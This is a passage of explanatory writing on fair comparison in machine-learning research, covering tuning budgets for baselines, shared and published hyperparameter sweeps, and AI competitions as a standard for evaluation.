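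An older method can keep an advantage even when budgets are matched, because researchers have often spent years finding good default settings for it. Ten further trials may then take it closer to its best than ten trials take a new method. Dehghani and colleagues worry that completely new approaches struggle against carefully tuned older ones. A plot of the expected best score against the budget also helps here because it can show that the new method is still improving when the baseline has levelled off.

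Shared code lets many groups use a baseline that one group has tuned. Kang and colleagues' library, for example, let other researchers compare with a much stronger BigGAN than the published one. But shared settings can favour the method they were first chosen for, as they probably did in Narang and colleagues' comparison.

Publishing every trial of a search takes almost no extra effort and saves others from repeating it. Lourie and colleagues tested part of their method on about 300 tuning runs that Tang and colleagues had made public, and Dehghani and colleagues reanalysed scores that Narang and colleagues had collected. Published sweeps also let readers correct a paper's conclusions. For example, Wen and colleagues' tables include a Muon run that beat the AdamW variant they had named as the best in that setting. For models too large to sweep, researchers can tune a small version and scale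 up the settings, provided the scaling rule suits each optimizer.

In a competition, each entrant tunes their own method and has a strong incentive to tune it well. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that ordinary benchmarks are no longer adequate for generative AI, partly because many tasks have no single correct answer. Organisers can also keep the test answers secret. Dehghani and colleagues cite an analysis of classification contests on the website Kaggle that found no significant overfitting from repeated use of the test data. But competitions rank complete entries, which often combine many techniques, so organisers or entrants still need ablations to learn which technique made the difference.
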